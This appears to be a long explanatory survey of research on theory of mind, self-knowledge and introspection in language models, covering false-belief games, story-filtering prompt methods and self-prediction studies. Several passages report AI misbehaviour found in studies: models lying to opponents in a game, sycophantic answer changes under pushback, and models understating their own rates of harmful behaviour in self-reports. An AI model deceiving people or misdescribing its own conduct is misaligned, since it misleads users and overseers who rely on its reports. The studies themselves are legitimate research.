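Their example is rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who makes the same move 100 times in a row. A win earns 1 point and a loss subtracts 1, so playing at random has a regret of about 1 per round. Llama-2-70B-Chat predicted the opponent's next move correctly 92% of the time, yet its regret was 0.86 per round. If it had played the move that beats its own prediction, its regret would have been 0.12. We therefore can't assume that these models will act on a good prediction, as people do when they know that rock is coming and play paper.

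### Scores for newer models

Llama-2 dates from 2023, and recent results are mixed. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 11,117 questions from nine existing benchmarks, including SimpleToM. GPT-5.6-Luna, one of the smaller and faster models of 2026, averaged 70.9%, and GPT-3.5 averaged 71.6%. It is hard to believe that nothing improved in three years, so these averages probably aren't a good guide to ability. The comparison also leaves out the largest 2026 models.

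Games separate the models better. In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and must pick the same word without communicating. One word suits the first player's profession, one suits the second's, one loosely suits both, and one is a common word unrelated to either. If only the first player knows both professions, both should choose the word that suits the second player's, because the second player knows only its own profession and can't work out the significance of the other words. Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated on that word almost every time, while most of the 14 models did so in 20–30% of games.

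When neither player knows the other's profession, both should choose the common word. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled with this case unless prompted to think about what the other player knew. The usual error was to pick a word that fitted the model's own profession, as though the other player knew that profession.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu et al., 2026) placed models in a simulated house where each agent has private information and can send only a few messages. On the hard tasks, Gemini-Pro answered 63% of questions about what its partners knew but completed only 7% of the tasks. No model succeeded on all three attempts at any hard task. The paper presents this as a gap between reporting beliefs and acting on them, but the researchers generated the hard tasks mostly from examples that current models had failed. On the standard tasks, Gemini-Pro answered 28% of the questions and completed 39%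 of the tasks. The size and even the direction of the gap seem to depend on how the tasks are chosen.

### Ask, Tell or Pass

A model that acts for someone also has to notice what it doesn't know itself. An earlier study, *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025), let models hand difficult quiz questions to a teammate. Many recent models were somewhat more likely to hand over the questions they would have got wrong, but the link was weak, with a partial correlation of at most 0.3. Not knowing, in that game, meant that the answer was missing from the model's weights.

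*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) created ignorance in another way, by having the player leave the room. The model plays as A, whom the prompt calls "you". B is A's teammate, and C and D are opponents. Anyone in the room sees everything that happens there, while anyone outside learns only who enters and leaves. The rules state that the description will not mention objects being moved while the player is away. At the end of each scenario, the prompt names the person who must say what a certain container holds, and a correct answer earns that person's team 1 point. Before the answer, the model can Ask someone what a container holds or Tell someone, either of which deducts half a point, or Pass, which deducts nothing.

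In one scenario about the teammate, everyone starts in the room. B puts an apple in the bag and leaves. D then moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag. B must then say what is in the bag. If the model passes, B will say "apple" and earn nothing. If it tells B about the ball, the team gains 1 point and loses half a point for telling, so the right action is Tell. If nobody had touched the apple, B would have been right without being told, and the model should have passed.

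In a scenario about the player, C puts an apple in the box, and then the player ("you") leaves the room while B, C and D stay. The model will have to say what is in the box. One of the others may have moved the apple in the meantime, so the right action is to ask B. GPT-5 passed without a reasoning trace.

In this second scenario, the model has no information about what happened after it left, so it doesn't have to pretend not to know, and no hidden fact can leak into its answer. It only has to recognize that its information may be out of date.

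Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024, some of them both with and without a reasoning trace. Each model saw 26 types of scenario ten times each, with different objects and containers each time. Ten people played each type once. Ackerman balanced the scenarios so that always choosing the same one of the two plausible actions would score 50%.

### Good at teammates, at chance on themselves

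Without a reasoning trace, recent models matched the ten human players at recognising when a teammate lacked knowledge. No model did notably better than chance at recognising when it might lack knowledge itself. Newer and more capable models did no better than older ones on this second task, and performance on it did not correlate with performance on any other task. The human players did about equally well on all the tasks.

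Ackerman ran two control experiments to find the source of the difficulty. The first replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed and left the rules and points unchanged. The second kept the story but asked the model a question with a one-word answer, such as whether it knew for certain what the box now contained. The table gives average accuracy for capable models without a reasoning trace (seven models in the first two columns, six in the last).

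| What the model must recognise | Playing the game | Game with knowledge listed | Direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it knows the contents itself | 53.2% | 91.9% | 61.5% |
| Whether its teammate knows them | 89.3% | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| Whether its teammate's belief is true or false | 64.3% | 97.4% | 99.7% (naming the false belief) |

On the first task, five of the seven models scored exactly 50% in the game, the score they would get by always passing. They evidently understood the game well enough to act correctly when they had the list. They did little better when asked directly, so most of them don't work out that they may be out of date. Their failure isn't only in turning knowledge into action, as it seemed to be with Mary and the crisps. Gemini 3 Flash is a partial exception, scoring 77.5% on the direct question and 50% in the game.

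As the third row shows, the models often paid in the game to tell teammates things the teammates already believed, even though they could name a teammate's false belief almost without error. Of the seven models, only GPT-5.2 did well here, at 98%. Ackerman writes that models older than GPT-5 fail all the tasks when they have no reasoning trace, but GPT-4o scored 90% on recognising whether its teammate knew, so the dividing line can't be that sharp.

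The list helped seven of the weakest models much less, and they reached only 49% on the task about themselves. Oddly, they did better than the capable models on the direct question about their own knowledge, scoring 74%. GPT-4o Mini scored only 16% on the ordinary false-belief question, and every time it erred, it named what was really in the container.

### More events and more changes of belief

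If models track what each player knows, the game should get harder when players' knowledge changes more often, but not when extra events leave that knowledge unchanged. Ackerman tested this with two further sets of scenarios. One added events that didn't change what anyone knew or believed. The other kept the number of events fixed but changed what players knew or believed more often, for instance by having someone move objects while B was out so that B's belief became false and then true again.

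Extra events had small and inconsistent effects on models without a reasoning trace, but extra changes of belief lowered accuracy on the tasks about other players. This fits the idea that the models keep a running record of who believes what and that its capacity is limited, although Ackerman calls the evidence only suggestive. A model that had simply learned to tell an absent teammate everything should not have done worse.

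### What a reasoning trace adds

With a reasoning trace, the best models were almost perfect on every task, and several recent ones matched the human players on the task about themselves. In the apple-in-the-box scenario, GPT-5 now wrote that the other three had stayed in the room and could have moved things, and it asked B. In their traces, models often restate what each player knows, which gives them much the same list that Ackerman supplied in the first control experiment.

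The largest gain came from not telling people things unnecessarily. When Claude Opus 4.6 had no trace, it gave up half a point to tell B about an orange that B had seen going into the bag. With a trace, it took this into account and passed. Traces also led to more lying, which the rules allow. When an opponent was about to give a correct answer, some models gave up half a point to tell the opponent something false. The newest versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than earlier ones.

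On the task about themselves, models did worse when they called the player "you" in their traces and better when they wrote "I", up to a point. In traces with very many uses of "I", they often insisted repeatedly that the player knew the answer. In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 wrote as "I", considered that someone might have moved a stapler after it left, and asked B. In a nearly identical scenario with a brick, it wrote as "you", copied out the rule about undescribed events, and still concluded that nothing had changed because nothing was described. In a third trace, it made the same mistake despite writing as "I".

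This is a correlation, and the pronoun may have no effect. The prompt says "you", so a model that keeps the word may be summarising the scenario as a reader would, without taking the player's position. Instructing models to use one pronoun or the other would help to show whether the choice matters.

### Other explanations for the failure

The evidence suggests that the capable models were not just confused by the game, although it takes a page to explain. These models coped with extra events, used the same rules correctly when they had the list, and answered questions about the teammate in the same scenarios almost perfectly.

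Memorised patterns are harder to exclude. In a reply to Kosinski, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to rule out simpler explanations such as associative learning, as people who study animals try to do. Ackerman searched four public collections of training text, about 4.6 trillion tokens, for twelve distinctive phrases from the game and found most of them rarely or not at all. The models have therefore probably not seen this game, but they have certainly seen stories about people who leave rooms. In the usual Sally-Anne story, the character who leaves ends up with a false belief, and a model that had learned this pattern would tell an absent teammate too much, as these models do. The effect of extra belief changes suggests that this learned pattern can't be the whole explanation.

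The scoring also means that a player could understand that the apple may have moved and still decide to pass. If p is the chance that the apple is still in the box, passing earns p points on average, and asking a truthful teammate earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so asking is better only if the apple is probably no longer in the box. One of DeepSeek-R1's failed traces includes this calculation. But most of the models also did poorly on the direct question, which involves no points.

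The most plausible explanation seems to be that models read these scenarios as they would stories. In most stories, if the narrator doesn't mention that someone moved the apple, nobody moved it. The reader also normally knows everything that has been narrated, even when the characters don't. A model that reads the scenario this way will treat "you" as the reader and assume that nothing happened beyond what is mentioned, which is what DeepSeek-R1 wrote about the brick.

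The experiment can't separate this habit from a special difficulty with modelling oneself, because the two tasks also differ in what the story describes. When the teammate is out of date, the story describes the change the teammate missed. When the player is out of date, it can't, so the model has to infer from the rules that there may have been a change. The list in the control experiment removes this difference by adding that things can happen while the player is out of the room, which is the inference the models fail to make. A fairer comparison would send the player and B out together and ask whether B knows for certain what is in the box. If models wrongly say that B knows, they are failing to infer events the story doesn't describe, and the failure has little to do with modelling themselves.

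The human players followed the rules and usually found the intended action, so the scenarios are clear enough for a careful reader. Ackerman recruited them through online groups interested in AI alignment, suspects they were more intelligent and attentive than average, and doesn't claim they represent people in general. Results from ten such players can't show how often ordinary readers would assume the apple stayed where it was. Children develop a comparable ability to recognise their own ignorance only after age five, later than they usually pass the Sally-Anne test, so people may find this harder too.

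## Answering from a character's limited view

Models often judged Mary as if she knew about the mould in her crisps, although they had just said that she didn't. One way to prevent this is to delete the mould from the story before asking about Mary, so that the model that answers doesn't see it.

Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced this method, SimToM, in *Think Twice*. They took the idea from simulation theory. SimToM uses one prompt to work out the character's point of view and another to answer from it:

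1. The first prompt contains the whole story and asks which events the character knows about.
2. The second prompt contains only the events that the model listed, followed by the question.

Their example is about a latte, and the question is what the woman believes the customer received.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Whole story | A woman fills a cup with steamed whole milk. A man swaps it for oat milk without her noticing. She adds cinnamon while he isn't looking. They both see the customer get the drink. |
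| After the first prompt | The woman fills a cup with steamed whole milk. She adds cinnamon. The customer gets the drink. |
| After the second prompt | She believes the customer got whole milk with cinnamon. |

If the question were about the man, the first step should keep the oat milk and leave out the cinnamon.

In the shortened story, the woman's belief is true, so a model that answers with the facts by default, as Steele and colleagues found that models do, will now be right. Assuming that nothing happened beyond what a story mentions probably hurt models in Ackerman's game, but it helps them here.

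### What the first tests found

Wilf and colleagues tested four models on two benchmarks. ToMi's stories come from templates in which people enter and leave rooms and move things between containers. BigToM has more natural stories, written by GPT-4. Each question has two possible answers. The table gives accuracy on false-belief questions when the model answered directly, reasoned step by step, or used SimToM.

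| Model | BigToM: direct | Step by step | SimToM | ToMi: direct | Step by step | SimToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.5% | 31.5% | 70.5% | 28.3% | 24.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 41.3% | 52.3% | 61.8% | 39.3% | 16.5% | 35.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 56.3% | 70.5% | 67.3% | 34.0% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4 | 89.0% | 93.3% | 92.0% | 25.5% | 74.3% | 87.8% |

SimToM beat each alternative in seven of eight comparisons, but some of its gains over step-by-step reasoning may be overstated. *PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) repeated the ToMi test with the same prompts, and GPT-3.5 scored 55% with step-by-step reasoning rather than the original 34%, while its SimToM score stayed at 81%. All four models are more than three years old, and even among these, SimToM did not help GPT-4 on BigToM.

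When Wilf and colleagues put both steps into a single prompt for GPT-3.5, accuracy fell to 51% on BigToM and 59% on ToMi. The model still had to list what the character knew before answering, but the hidden event was in its context, and it often answered based on what had really happened. Using two prompts was not enough by itself either, since accuracy was 37% and 32% when the first prompt asked for general reasoning instead of the character's view.

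Three worked examples of filtering raised the scores to 90.5% and 85.5%. The researchers also paid four people to filter the stories without seeing the questions. Given their versions, GPT-3.5 scored 96% on both benchmarks, so most of its errors with SimToM came from the filtering step.

### Working out who saw what

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) split the filtering into two steps in *Perceptions to Beliefs*. In their method, PercepToM, the model first lists who perceived each event. A simple program then keeps the events whose lists include the character, and the model answers from those.

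In one story, Ella and Lucas are in a cellar, and some boots are in a cupboard. Lucas leaves for the porch, and Ella moves the boots to the pantry. The model should list both characters as witnesses to the boots being in the cupboard, but only Ella as a witness to the move. The text for Lucas then includes only what he witnessed: he enters the cellar, the boots are in the cupboard, he leaves, and he enters the porch. When the model is asked where Lucas will look for the boots, the cupboard is the only place this text gives for them.

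Jung and colleagues also tested whether deletion is still necessary when models are given the correct list of who saw each event. In one condition, the models received the whole story with these lists. In the other, they received only the events that the character had perceived. The table shows accuracy on ToMi.

| Model | False belief: whole story, labelled | False belief: unseen events deleted | True belief: whole story, labelled | True belief: unseen events deleted |
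|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 38% | 99% | 97% | 99% |
| Llama-3-70B | 32% | 98% | 81% | 68% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 61% | 97% | 89% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 99% | 85% | 66% |

The false-belief results are strong evidence for SimToM's principle that the model should answer from text that leaves out what the character doesn't know. When Claude could read about the move, it usually answered wrong, even with a correct label showing that Lucas had missed it. The two conditions also differed in format (a labelled list versus plain text), but this seems unlikely to explain a 60-point gap.

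Three of these models oddly did worse on true-belief questions, even though the filter removes little text when the character saw everything relevant. An earlier method, SymbolicToM, avoids this problem by also changing the question. It turns "Where will Bob look for the celery?" into "Where is the celery?" GPT-4o answered every true-belief question correctly with this method. Asking about a person may lead a model to assume the person is mistaken, much as the word "thinks" did for the OLMo 2 models.

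Deletion also made a large difference in conversations. In the FANToM benchmark, people leave a group chat and return after missing part of it. A model scores only if it correctly answers five types of question about the same missed information. PercepToM raised GPT-4o's score on FANToM's false-belief cases from 2% to 57%.

### When the filter makes mistakes

Outside an experiment, nobody supplies the correct labels, so the model has to do the filtering itself. Jeon and Lee describe how this can go wrong. In one story, Liam sees a radish in a crate and leaves the yard, then Owen moves the radish to a bottle. When GPT-3.5 had to list what Liam knew, it kept only his arrival and departure. With the radish no longer mentioned in the text, the model chose the bottle instead of the crate.

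In another story, a baker called Amaury takes a jar of raisins, his assistant replaces it with a jar of sultanas, and Amaury doesn't notice. GPT-3.5 kept the swap but deleted the sentence about his not noticing. The deletion makes some sense, since Amaury can't be aware of having missed something, but the remaining text read as though he knew about the swap, and the model answered "sultanas". In a sample of 50 false-belief questions from ToMi, GPT-3.5 treated unseen events as known in 18% and known events as unseen in 30%.

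Jeon and Lee blame the requirement to output an edited story, because models tend to reason less well when they must follow a strict format. Their own method, PICTURE, leaves the story intact and prompts the model to explain in its own words what the character knows and doesn't know, then to think step by step. The model might write that Liam does not know Owen moved the radish. With PICTURE, the two error rates fell to 2% and 6%. On false-belief questions from BigToM, GPT-4o scored 96.5% with PICTURE and 91.5% with SimToM. On those from FANToM, it scored 91.5% with PICTURE and 79.6% with SimToM. Adding a deletion step after PICTURE's explanation lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on FANToM from 58% to 35%.

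This is mostly evidence against deletion by an unreliable filter, rather than against deletion in general. With PICTURE, GPT-3.5 scored 86% on BigToM and 83.5% on ToMi, well below the 96% it reached with stories that people had filtered, though the samples of questions differed. A model also can't recover a sentence that was wrongly deleted, whereas it can detect its mistake if it still has the whole story.

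PICTURE's success also shows that it matters how a prompt presents a character's ignorance. With Jung and colleagues' labels, a model had to notice that Lucas's name was missing from a list and work out what that implied. A sentence stating that Liam doesn't know about the move leaves the model much less to work out. The reminders that helped Claude with Mary and the crisps worked in a similar way.

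### Inferring a belief from an action

Deletion works when the story states what the character saw, but often the only evidence is what the character does next. For example, Kavya, a florist, sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them, and the story doesn't mention whether she notices. She then starts arranging the roses into a bouquet for a customer. A reader concludes that she still thinks they are fresh, because she would be unlikely to use roses she knew were damaged.

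Wilf and colleagues left questions of this type out of their BigToM tests, but *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) included them. With SimToM, GPT-4o was right 75% of the time when the character was unaware of the change and 25% of the time when the character was aware of it. It chose "unaware" 75% of the time in both cases, so its answers did not reflect the evidence. Without SimToM, GPT-4o scored 62% and 63.5%, respectively.

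Real texts leave even more unsaid. Wilf and colleagues tried SimToM on 30 questions about everyday situations, including a blog post about someone who hadn't replied to a message. GPT-3.5 correctly inferred from a passing mention of studying that the person might be busy with schoolwork. In other cases it invented a viewpoint with no basis in the text.

AutoToM handles Kavya's case by building an explicit model of her and applying Bayes' rule:

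P(belief | action) ∝ P(action | belief, goal) × P(belief)

The language model proposes possible beliefs and goals and estimates each probability, and AutoToM combines the probabilities with ordinary arithmetic. AutoToM began with a small model of Kavya that included the state of the roses, what she observed and what she believed. This gave a probability of 0.50 that she thought the roses were fresh. It then added her goal and her action, and the probability rose to 0.97. From even odds, that rise amounts to estimating that her action was about 32 times more likely if she thought the roses were fresh than if she didn't. AutoToM adds a variable only when the gain in certainty outweighs a small penalty for complexity. If the result is still too uncertain, it includes earlier parts of the story.

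Across five benchmarks, AutoToM averaged 81% with GPT-4o, compared with 65% for SimToM and 63% for GPT-4o alone. It needs about 30 language model calls per question, and it can fail by generating irrelevant hypotheses or leaving out a relevant variable. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) presents an algorithm that relies less on the language model's estimates. The algorithm lists combinations of goals, rewards, costs and beliefs, and uses the length of the shortest path to each goal to determine which actions make sense.

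### Keeping several hypotheses

A character's thoughts may also change as the story goes on. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, track them with a method called thought-tracing. The language model first infers what the character perceives at each point. It then writes four hypotheses about the character's thoughts, and revises them as the story continues. After each action, it rates how likely that action would be under each hypothesis, choosing from six options between "very likely (around 90%)" and "very unlikely (below 10%)". Each hypothesis then gets the weight

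wᵢ = p(aₜ | hᵢ, story so far) / Σⱼ p(aₜ | hⱼ, story so far)

where aₜ is the latest action, hᵢ is the hypothesis, and the sum runs over all four hypotheses.

Suppose David opens a cabinet containing mugs and plates, closes it and walks to the fridge. The four hypotheses are that he wants milk, a mug, a plate or a book. If the model's ratings convert to 0.9 for milk and 0.1 for each of the others, they add up to 1.2, so milk gets a weight of 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75 and the others get about 0.08 each.

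Thought-tracing then checks whether the weight is concentrated on too few hypotheses. A common measure is the effective number of hypotheses, 1 / Σwᵢ², which is 4 when all the weights are equal and about 1.7 here. When this number is below 2, the method draws four new hypotheses from the old ones in proportion to their weights. On average, three of them will be about milk. If the four become too similar, the model rephrases them.

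Thought-tracing raised GPT-4o's accuracy on a reworded version of ToMi from 59.5% to 76%. OpenAI's o1, which writes a long reasoning trace, reached at most 73%. But o1 did better on questions about people searching a home for something, scoring 76.5% against 69% for GPT-4o with thought-tracing and step-by-step reasoning.

Much of the benefit seems to come from working out what the character perceived. On the reworded ToMi, GPT-4o lost 16 points when the researchers removed that step, but only 4 when they gave all hypotheses equal weight. Weighting the hypotheses can't help if the right one is missing. When a person repeatedly saw an object and left it alone, models often guessed that the person was looking for it. In David's case, they might propose only mugs and plates.

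### Nested beliefs and newer models

Filtering a story down to what one character knows can still leave the model with the hard part of a nested question, such as where Ella thinks Lucas will look for the boots. Ella moved the boots herself, so the filtered story includes the move, and the model still has to ignore it when reasoning about Lucas, who didn't see it. A complete solution would filter the story again, keeping only what Ella knows Lucas saw.

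In tests by Zhang and colleagues, SimToM still raised GPT-4o's accuracy on Hi-ToM, a benchmark of nested beliefs, from 50% to 71%. On questions with four levels of belief, accuracy rose from 25% to 57.5%.

The newest models gain little or nothing. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) gave four of them 1,800 questions on higher-order theory of mind, without extended reasoning in the main tests.

| Model | Step by step | SimToM | HopTrace |
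|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 59.4% | 57.6% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.1% | 59.2% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.7% | 40.8% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.6% | 40.7% | 72.3% |

HopTrace is the paper's own method. Its scores show that these models can still benefit from help with difficult questions, just not from SimToM.

Many models no longer need help with simple stories. Kim and colleagues asked 510 people to answer 600 BigToM questions again, and kept only the 249 on which more than 90% agreed. GPT-4o answered 98% of these correctly without any special method. Unclear stories and wrong answer keys therefore probably explain some of the room for improvement that earlier studies found on BigToM.

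Smaller models still make many mistakes, but SimToM is seldom the best way to reduce them. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) compared several prompting methods on three models and four benchmarks, and SimToM came first in only one of the twelve combinations. However, its version of SimToM left the original story in the second prompt, so it did not test the effect of removing it. Reminding Llama-3.1-8B of what the character knew raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour in stories like Mary's from 29% to 63%.

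A reasoning trace doesn't reliably replace these methods either, although it helped a lot in Ackerman's game. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally do no better on theory-of-mind tasks than similar models that answer without a long trace. In Kim and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning effort correctly answered 99.5% of false-belief questions on the reworded ToMi, but only 28.5% of true-belief questions. A model would get similar scores by assuming nearly every character is mistaken.

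## Predicting one's own behaviour

Researchers can check a model's answer to a hypothetical question about itself by giving the real task to a fresh run of the model. They can't check predictions about Sally or Noor this way, because those characters exist only in stories.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) used this method in the experiment that most later work responds to. In one example, a model asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount" might write "Fuji". The hypothetical version quotes the same task and asks for the second character of the response the model would give. A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u".

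If the researchers had asked for the response itself, the model could have ignored the hypothetical wording, completed the sentence with "Fuji" as usual, and been right without predicting anything. To answer "u", it has to work out what its completion would be and then identify the second letter. It has to do this without writing "Fuji" down, because Binder and colleagues did not allow a reasoning trace. They also asked whether the model would continue a sequence with an even number, and whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options.

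A model can score well on self-prediction questions by always guessing its most common answer. For example, if it continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always predicting "even" will be right 80% of the time. Binder and colleagues therefore counted self-prediction as a success only when it was more accurate than this strategy.

### Training models to predict themselves

At first, the models did about as well as that baseline. The researchers then fine-tuned them on about 30,000 hypothetical questions with the correct answers. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrow task. The training questions came from six sets of prompts, such as Wikipedia sentences and sequences of countries, and the test questions from six others, such as sequences of animals. GPT-4o's accuracy on the test sets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

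This alone doesn't show that GPT-4o has any special knowledge of itself, since anyone who had studied 30,000 examples of its behaviour might predict it equally well. To rule this out, Binder and colleagues say that a model introspects on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. "I am GPT-4o" does not count as introspection even when true, because it was probably in the training data or the prompt.

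To apply the definition, the researchers trained a second model on the first one's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy. GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama with only 31.8% accuracy after training on the same facts. When GPT-4o was the target, it predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy and Llama predicted it with 36.6%, so Llama isn't simply better at the task. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 training examples, so more examples would not have helped much. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, had an advantage of less than one percentage point in predicting itself.

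The trained models also gave sensible probabilities to their less likely answers. If a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second letter 70% of the time and "e" 30%. On questions like this, self-prediction training cut Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, although the training data had included only its most likely answer to each prompt. Training another model to predict Llama reduced the error only to 21.3.

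Binder and colleagues also changed a model's behaviour without telling it anything new about itself. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In their example, the model continued the sequence France, Japan, Portugal with Somalia before this fine-tuning and with China afterwards. If it had memorised facts about itself, it should still predict "o" as the second letter of its answer. On prompts where the answer had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

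### The self-simulation hypothesis

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models do this by self-simulation. Earlier layers would work out the completion "Fuji", using the same machinery that normally produces it, and later layers would pick out the "u". This would explain why the predictions followed the changed behaviour, since the simulation would run on the changed weights. It would also explain the sensible probabilities. But the evidence comes only from the models' answers, as the study did not examine their activations.

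Activation patching, the method used to trace beliefs about Bob's bottle, could test the hypothesis. If an open model simulates its response, researchers should find "Fuji" in its middle layers while it works on the hypothetical question. Replacing "Fuji" there with "Etna" should change the answer from "u" to "t". The same activations should also lead to "Fuji" when the model completes the sentence itself.

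Self-simulation would also explain some of the failures. Models did no better than the baseline at predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of a response. The second letter of "Fuji" depends on one word, which a model can compute in a single pass through its layers, but a review takes hundreds of passes, each depending on the words chosen before it. A model that has to answer at once cannot run them all.

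The training did not carry over to most other kinds of self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues tested this with the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Rudolf Laine and colleagues had released earlier in 2024 to measure models' knowledge of themselves and their circumstances. They found a consistent improvement on only one task, in which models predict their own tokens, much as they had in training. The training also didn't clearly help copies of a model coordinate on the same answer without communicating. This is a little surprising, because a model that can simulate its own answer has a good guide to a copy's answer, although each copy must also allow for the other's attempt to coordinate.

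Models could learn to predict their own sycophancy, but no more accurately than other models could. Llama learned to predict whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", with 74.5% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama's behaviour with 76.5% accuracy.

### Does the model know more than an outsider?

Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own minds. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without observing your own behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the corresponding claim about language models the "privileged access hypothesis". The hypothesis is that a model can access information about its own workings that outsiders cannot reliably get from its behaviour.

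Llama's 17-point advantage over GPT-4o is evidence for this, but there is another possible explanation. What a model finds plausible is also what it tends to say. If two models differ, each may therefore predict itself better than the other can, simply by reporting what seems plausible to it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tried to rule this out by testing 21 open models, some of which were near-twins that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They gave each model pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured its preference directly from the probabilities it assigned to them:

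Δ = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The researchers also asked the model which sentence was better. If it can introspect, its stated preferences should match its own probabilities more closely than those of a nearly identical model, but they didn't. The correlation between a model's stated preferences and its own probabilities was at most 0.25. A simpler test, in which models chose between two possible next words, showed no privileged access either.

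This conflicts less with Binder and colleagues' result than it seems to, because these models were not trained in self-prediction, and untrained models also did poorly in *Looking Inward*. The objection about similarity still applies to the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o. The test with changed behaviour partly addresses it, since the two versions of GPT-4o were closely related and the predictions still fitted the newer one better. Training two nearly identical models to predict each other would be a stronger test.

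*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter definition, under which a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Someone who reads a thermometer to find out whether they have a fever is not introspecting, because anyone else could read it too.

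One experiment tested whether models can report their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a program picks tokens. Four GPT and Gemini models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" when the prompt had asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when it had asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They also judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same sentences. These results show how a report can look introspective without being so, but temperature is a hard case. The program normally applies it after the model has computed its logits, so the model can infer it only from the words already chosen.

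Some results are more favourable. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models with no special training to predict features of their own responses, such as the third or tenth word. On average, the models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), but this comparison doesn't control for how similar the predicting model is to the one it predicts. The researchers also asked GPT-5.2 to predict what it would choose in ethical dilemmas after reasoning at length. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. However, the measure of closeness penalises confident errors heavily, so the predictions may have scored better partly because they were less certain.

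*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped other models predict its behaviour more than explanations from models in other families, even stronger ones. A model that can see its own reasoning trace has an advantage here, but the effect also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't write one. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the evidence on models' privileged access to themselves as mixed, which seems right.

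### From single responses to general habits

Developers have little need to ask a model about the second letter of a response, because they can run the model and see. It would be more useful to ask how often it would lie under pressure or misuse a tool, especially in situations that are hard to test. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared such self-reports with measured behaviour in nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

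For example, a model estimated how often it would abandon a correct answer when challenged, in each of many exam subjects. Blandfort and Pawar then correlated these estimates with the real rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates rose and fell exactly with the real rates, and 0 would mean that they did not help predict them. The table gives averages over nine types of test.

| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Correlation with its real behaviour |
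|---|---|
| Its estimates about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its estimates about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its estimates about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' estimates about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Models' estimates of their own behaviour improved after they saw the questions, but these estimates fitted their own behaviour (0.27) hardly better than they fitted other models' behaviour (0.25). The three largest models showed no clear advantage over the smaller ones. These results suggest that the models were drawing on a general picture of how AI assistants behave.

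From a description alone, models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. A model's assurance that it would not do something harmful is therefore weak evidence.

Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder and colleagues' training on four newer models and checked whether it improved these broader self-reports.

| Model | Accuracy on single responses, before and after training | Correlation of general self-reports with behaviour, before and after |
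|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

The models became much better at predicting single responses, but their descriptions of their general habits hardly improved. Blandfort and Pawar tentatively suggest that when a model processes a prompt, its activations already contain information about the response it would give, so training only has to teach it to report that information. No single pass contains the rate at which the model gives in to pushback over hundreds of prompts. This explanation fits the self-simulation hypothesis. Training models directly on such rates helped them predict those rates, but the gains were narrow, and the training also changed the behaviour they were learning to describe.

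### What would have changed the answer

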